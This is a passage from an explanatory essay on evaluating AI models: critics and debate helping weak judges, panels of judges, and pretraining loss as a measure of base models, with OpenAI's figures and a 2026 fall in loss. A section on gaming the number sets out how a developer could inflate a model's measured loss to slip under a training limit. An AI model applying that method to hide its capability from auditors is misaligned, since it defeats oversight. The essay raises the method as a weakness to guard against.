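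They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In three of the five pairings of models, the critic raised the score by between 7 and 16 points. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself, while Opus 4.6 could solve 61%, but a critic raised Opus 4.5's score as a judge of Opus 4.6 by 15.7 points. With a critic, the judges in these three pairings were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer.

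The other two pairings showed no gain. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could add little. These judges also checked less for themselves when a critic was present. gpt-oss-20b worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the proposer, but in only 16% to 31% when it also heard from a critic. It summarised the critic's opinion when it should have checked it.

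Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single written critique would give nearly the same help with less work. The study tested only five pairings, though, so its account of when a critic helps is still a hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues also chose problems that a computer could mark, and they do not know whether the results apply to research plans or writing.

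Debate can help people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about obscure scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view. After people read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for one statement, sometimes the false one, did not help. The gain from debate is large, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

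Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Adding more judges

In Mahran's theory, a new judge helps a panel only by telling apart two inputs that no existing member can. If a panel's only judge reads just the final answer, ten more judges who do the same would add nothing. Adding a judge who reads only the reasoning would help, because the two together could tell Ana's system from Ben's.

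Real judges also make random mistakes, which a panel can average out even if its members are alike. But the evidence so far suggests that shared mistakes matter more for AI judges. In the transcript study, averaging three judges was generally little better than using one, although it reduced the error on the mathematics models of early 2025 from 3.97 to 2.75. Carro and colleagues found that no kind of panel significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. When the members of a panel were alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in diverse panels. Panels of people did much better, and weighted voting raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

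### From right answers to better systems

Debates and critiques help a judge decide whether an answer is right, and this does not automatically show which system is better. The obvious next step is to count how many of each system's answers the judge accepts. If a system is right on a share b of questions, and the judge accepts a share t of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, then

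share accepted = t × b + f × (1 − b).

Suppose one system is right 60% of the time and another 80%, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 70% of the first system's answers and 80% of the second's, which ranks them correctly but halves the gap. If a critic helps the judge cut its acceptance of wrong answers to 30%, the figures become 66% and 78%. As long as the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are the same for every system, equal steps in accuracy will appear as equal but smaller steps, and the judge could be used to test Goedecke's supposition.

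But t and f may change as systems improve. If the better system's solutions are harder to follow, the judge might accept only 70% of its right answers. It would then accept 62% of the better system's answers and 66% of the worse one's, and rank them in the wrong order despite the critic's help. The choice of critic can also distort the comparison. If each system criticises its own work, the better system also faces the better critic, and may be marked down for errors that the other system's critic would have missed. A fair comparison needs the same critic for both systems. It also needs a sample of each system's answers that are already known to be right or wrong, to measure how often the judge misjudges each system.

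## Pretraining loss as a measure of the base model

A weak judge can mark a better answer as worse, but pretraining loss needs no judge because the model's predictions are scored against the text itself. Goedecke's second premise, that people cannot easily see how much smarter someone is than they are, therefore doesn't apply. Anyone who has the model's probabilities can calculate the loss with simple arithmetic.

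### From probabilities to one number

Suppose a model has read the first four words of the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The three remaining tokens are "is", "Canberra" and the full stop. Before each one, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

1. Look up the probability that the model gave to the token that does come next. A weak model might give 50% to "is", 10% to "Canberra" (because it leans towards "Sydney") and 80% to the full stop.
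2. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, which gives 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22. A token the model was certain of would add nothing, and one to which it gave no chance at all would add an infinite amount.
3. Average the three numbers to get 1.07. This is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity.
4. Raise e to the power of the loss to get the perplexity, here 2.92. The model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely tokens.

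For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens), and perplexity = e^loss.

| Token | Weaker model | −ln p | Stronger model | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Canberra | 10% | 2.30 | 80% | 0.22 |
| . | 80% | 0.22 | 80% | 0.22 |
| Loss | | 1.07 | | 0.38 |
| Perplexity | | 2.92 | | 1.46 |

The stronger model has a lower loss only because it gives "Canberra" a higher probability. Someone who believes Australia's capital is Sydney would still calculate both losses correctly.

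Loss also has a natural unit, the bit. A program that predicts text well can compress it well, because it can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. A token with probability p takes about −log2 p bits, so cutting the loss by 0.1 nats per token saves about 144 bits per thousand tokens, whether the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.9 or from 0.8 to 0.7. As a measure of prediction, loss is therefore at least an interval scale, and unlike those of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its equal steps don't depend on a curve that researchers chose.

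Telling two models apart this way takes little text. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's on OpenAI's test text. If the difference between their losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2,500 tokens would give an 80% chance of showing that GPT-4.5 predicts better. A real test would need more tokens because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but scoring a few dozen pages of text costs much less than collecting 400 careful votes.

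### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures loss on its internal code. The text has to be new to the model, because a model can predict a passage it has memorised without understanding it. Glenn Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff who consider the code their best test because they know it isn't publicly available. They joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

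Pachocki published the figures in November 2026 to support shared limits on AI development, which companies would not cross until they could monitor their models better. The table gives four of his values. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the actual next token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
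| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| A 2026 model that began to produce major mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

These small differences in loss compound across tokens. Over 100 tokens of code, GPT-4 gives the actual text about 3,000 times (e^8) the probability that GPT-3.5 does. Compared with GPT-4, GPT-4.5 gives it about 30 times the probability, and the 2026 model about three million times.

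We can test Goedecke's supposition on this scale. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, so an equal step would have put GPT-5 at about 0.83. Its actual loss was almost certainly much higher. OpenAI's o3, released four months before GPT-5, was at 0.902, and GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, was still close to GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes that even GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's base models seem to have reached 0.83 only later that year.

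So people who thought around the time of GPT-5 that base models had stalled were largely right by this measure, although few of them could have known it.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The published figures may not correct for this, and a correction could alter the conclusion. Loss is an average per token, so it rises if the same text has fewer tokens. Suppose the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. Then GPT-4.5's loss per old token would be 0.876 × 0.95 = 0.83, and its step down from GPT-4 would equal the step to GPT-4. If GPT-5's uncorrected loss was about 0.90, its corrected step down from GPT-4 would still be only about two thirds of the step to GPT-4. OpenAI has published both tokenizers, so outsiders could estimate the correction by counting tokens in other code.

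### Did voters miss a large step?

GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o had looked modest in blind votes, either because people missed a large improvement or because the improvement was small. Measured by pretraining loss, it was small. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 was 0.028, about 35% of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's testers gave GPT-4.5 a lead of 49 Elo points on everyday requests, which is 33% of the 147 points by which GPT-4 reportedly beat GPT-3.5. The close match between these percentages is probably partly luck, since the testers were judging finished products rather than base models, and their preference for GPT-4.5 was nearly twice as strong on professional requests. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that they missed a large improvement.

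This comparison should also hold after correcting for the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared the old tokenizer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 probably shared the new one, so a 5% correction would change the ratio only from 35% to 33%.

Without a correction, the same figures weaken the reply that people should have compared GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4. GPT-4o's loss was only about 0.006 below GPT-4's, so comparing with the older model would have made the step only slightly bigger. With the 5% correction, however, GPT-4o's loss was already about 0.05 below GPT-4's, and the reply is a good one.

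*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates that GPT-4.5's improvement on benchmarks, though small, was at least as good as the trend from earlier models would suggest for a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The essay adds that researchers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to improve models, so that GPT-4o was several times smaller than GPT-4 and performed at least as well.

A small fall in loss could also hide a large gain in ability, because the average gives equal weight to every token. In 1,000 tokens of code, for example, 990 might be routine and ten might depend on understanding a difficult bug. If a model raises the probability of those ten from 5% to 50%, its loss falls by 0.023. Raising the probability of every routine token from 80% to 82% would reduce the loss by about the same amount, though a programmer would care much more about the first improvement.

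### The same loss with different abilities

Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks people's impressions of real-world performance. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki gives several cases where loss doesn't track capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | all three nearly equal | 130 |
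| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Ranking OpenAI's four models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, but it comes third on the index, behind the reasoning models o3 and o1.

We can roughly estimate how much the base model contributed to o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, or about 360 points per unit of loss. At that rate, o3's loss, which was 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, would account for less than one point of its lead. This estimate is on the high side because it attributes all 10 points to the base model, though OpenAI had also changed GPT-4.5's post-training.

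But the rate can't be constant, because a constant rate would put GPT-4 about 29 points above GPT-3.5, and Epoch AI estimates a gap of about 7. The older models' scores are uncertain, but the gap could be 29 points only if the errors were almost as large as their intervals allow. So either the same fall in loss raises the index more at lower losses, or loss and the index measure rather different things. In either case, steady progress on one measure would not be steady on the other, even if post-training never changed.

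Ivanov's estimate for downloadable models is more systematic. It rests on 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of their base models himself, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

ECI = constant + b × loss + g × release date.

The yearly gain among models with equal loss, g, was 6.9 points, with an interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best such models were gaining 13.3 points a year overall, which gives Ivanov's ratio of 52%. The formula fitted the scores well (R² = 0.90), and the result stayed within its margin of error when he varied the method.

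The leading companies' models have sometimes improved much faster than this at fixed loss. o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o and scores 22 points higher, a gain of more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate. This is partly because his sample contains only reasoning models, while o3 gained from the move to reasoning. But GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 points, about 25 more than GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier.

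The 52% supports splitting the credit for recent progress equally between post-training and the base model only if their effects add together, as Ivanov's formula assumes. They might multiply instead, because reinforcement learning may achieve more with a better base model. Suppose ability is the product of the two, and both start at 1. Doubling the quality of the base model would raise ability by 1, tripling the quality of post-training would raise it by 2, and doing both would raise it by 5. The extra 2 points come from improving both, so no division of the credit is clearly right.

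### The fall in 2026

After years of slow change, OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in early 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of its released models, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. A step as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one.

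The multiple of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The steeper line is also based on less than a year of releases.

The earlier line also describes the period poorly, because its slope of 0.022 averages a steep drop and a near standstill. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by only about 0.008 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3, with the much larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. The first drop works out to between 0.08 and almost 0.3 a year, depending on whether we date GPT-3.5 to March 2022 or to ChatGPT's launch that November. The pace of 2026 may therefore be a return to the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

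gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, defends something close to this view. OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models successfully, according to gw, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with pretraining, it could apply all that research together and use computing power that it had not been able to exploit. gw considers this the explanation to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

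The loss figures fit this account fairly well. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had only got back to the level of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. The later fall to 0.76 went far beyond OpenAI's earlier results, so recovery alone can't explain it, but stored-up research and computing power could.

The next models should help to settle whether OpenAI has merely been catching up. If it has, its progress should slow towards its average pace since GPT-4, a fall in loss of roughly 0.04 a year. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at its recent pace, or in one and a half to two years at its average pace.

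### Why test scores did not speed up with it

If a lower loss means a smarter model, test scores should have started to rise faster in 2026 as well. According to Techkoll, METR found no such change in the ECI or in its own index. Epoch AI instead dates the acceleration in test scores to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing.

Looking at each company separately does not reduce the mismatch. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models roughly doubled their pace on the ECI only in late 2025. On this view, each company's progress sped up once, when it began to use reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. If so, the trends in OpenAI's test scores and its pretraining loss changed about a year and a half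 apart.

Techkoll summarises an explanation that three METR researchers suggested in a research note of December 5. Models may also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long passages of reasoning before an answer. Getting better at this can raise test scores while loss stays almost the same, and both indexes let models write as much as they need.

This could hide a break. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that better use of long reasoning added 12 points to the index in 2025 and better base models added 2, and that in 2026 they added 4 and 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though the base model's contribution had grown fivefold.

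This requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up, which sounds like a coincidence, though less of one if a company had moved people and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. Someone could test it by giving all the models the same questions and making them answer immediately, without reasoning. If the explanation is right, those scores should start rising faster in 2026.

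Users' votes are no clearer, since voters on Arena scarcely distinguished the leading models at the end of 2026. The best outside sign of a change is in mathematics, where major results began to appear as OpenAI's loss fell. The timing supports Pachocki's view that better prediction leads to new abilities, but the same systems also had extensive post-training and long computing times, so it is hard to say what the base model added. Nobody could foresee the results from the loss figures, either. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

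### Which text, and whose tokens

All of OpenAI's figures are for one kind of text, and a different mixture of text can change the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.8 on code and 2.6 on fiction, while model B has 0.9 and 2.4. B has the lower average loss on a test that is half code and half fiction (1.65 against 1.70), but A has the lower average if 80% of the test is code (1.16 against 1.20). *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by measuring separately how well models predict each of 546 kinds of text.

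The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this problem about OpenAI's chart. Companies now train their models on more code, which should lower the loss on code even if the models are no better at anything else. Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though he notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test text.

Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring. He measured loss on three mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all more recent than anything in the models' training data. The three losses were strongly correlated, and his estimate hardly changed with the mixture. But he tested models from companies other than OpenAI, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on OpenAI's base models.

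Comparing loss between companies is even harder. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so its figures and OpenAI's come from different tests. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models also use many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token even when the predictions are equally good. If a passage has a total loss of 100, a tokenizer that splits it into 100 tokens gives an average of 1.00, and one that splits it into 125 tokens gives 0.80. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and several OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment isn't hard.

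For these reasons, according to oaoage, one can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves. But even the slopes depend on the tokenizer. If both companies cut their total loss on that passage by 10 in a year, their average losses per token would fall by 0.10 and 0.08. It is safer to compare how much each company has sped up relative to its own past, because the number of tokens cancels out. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had already been falling steadily.

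### Gaming the number

A company that wants to look advanced can train on text that resembles the test. A limit based on loss would instead tempt companies to make strong models look weak. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would surely be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Ivanov gives an extreme example, in which a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

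A less conspicuous method would be to shrink every probability by a tenth and spread the rest evenly over all possible tokens. This would raise the loss on each actual token by up to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model with a true loss of 0.62 would appear to have a loss of about 0.72 and stay on the permitted side of a limit at 0.70. The model's most likely token would never change, and the developer could undo the adjustment at any time.

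An auditor with access to the model would probably spot such a crude trick. Choosing how much code to include in training, or how to format the test, would be harder to call cheating. Davidmanheim still considers loss harder to game than most alternatives, provided nobody deliberately sabotages it. Outright fraud is also less of a worry when a company publishes figures voluntarily than when the figures determine what it may build.

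### The unknown floor

No model can reduce the loss on real text to zero. A programmer naming a variable might choose "total" or "sum", and even a perfect predictor could only give each its correct probability. The average of this unavoidable uncertainty is the lowest possible loss, and nobody knows its value for OpenAI's code.

The size of a step depends on the floor if progress is measured as the share of avoidable loss removed. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 removed 29% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.40, but 58% if it is 0.65. The number of bits saved is the same in both cases.

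As models approach the floor, their loss must level off, even if they are still getting smarter. They might have learned nearly everything that helps to predict this particular code while still improving at problems it doesn't contain. Pretraining loss can therefore saturate much as a benchmark does, but this is harder to recognize because the best possible loss isn't known.

### What outsiders can measure

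Anyone with enough computing power can measure the loss of a base model that its developer has released for download. Ivanov did this, but had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't measure the base model's loss, because they have access only to the post-trained model, and post-training changes the probabilities the model assigns to text.

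If a company let people use its base model but showed them only the text it produced, they could still estimate its loss. They would give the model the beginning of a passage, ask for the next token 1,000 times, and count how often it produced the one that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 40%, the estimate would usually be within about three percentage points. The method works badly for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would probably never appear in 1,000 attempts, yet it adds 9.2 to the total loss, as much as ten ordinary tokens. With enough samples, though, observers could in principle measure steady improvement in a base model from its written outputs alone, even if it was far more capable than they were.

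Outsiders depend on companies to disclose their loss figures, and companies have a competitive reason not to. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Anthropic was more guarded when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the full version contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside knowledge. Anthropic published its loss curve a month later, after OpenAI had published its own.
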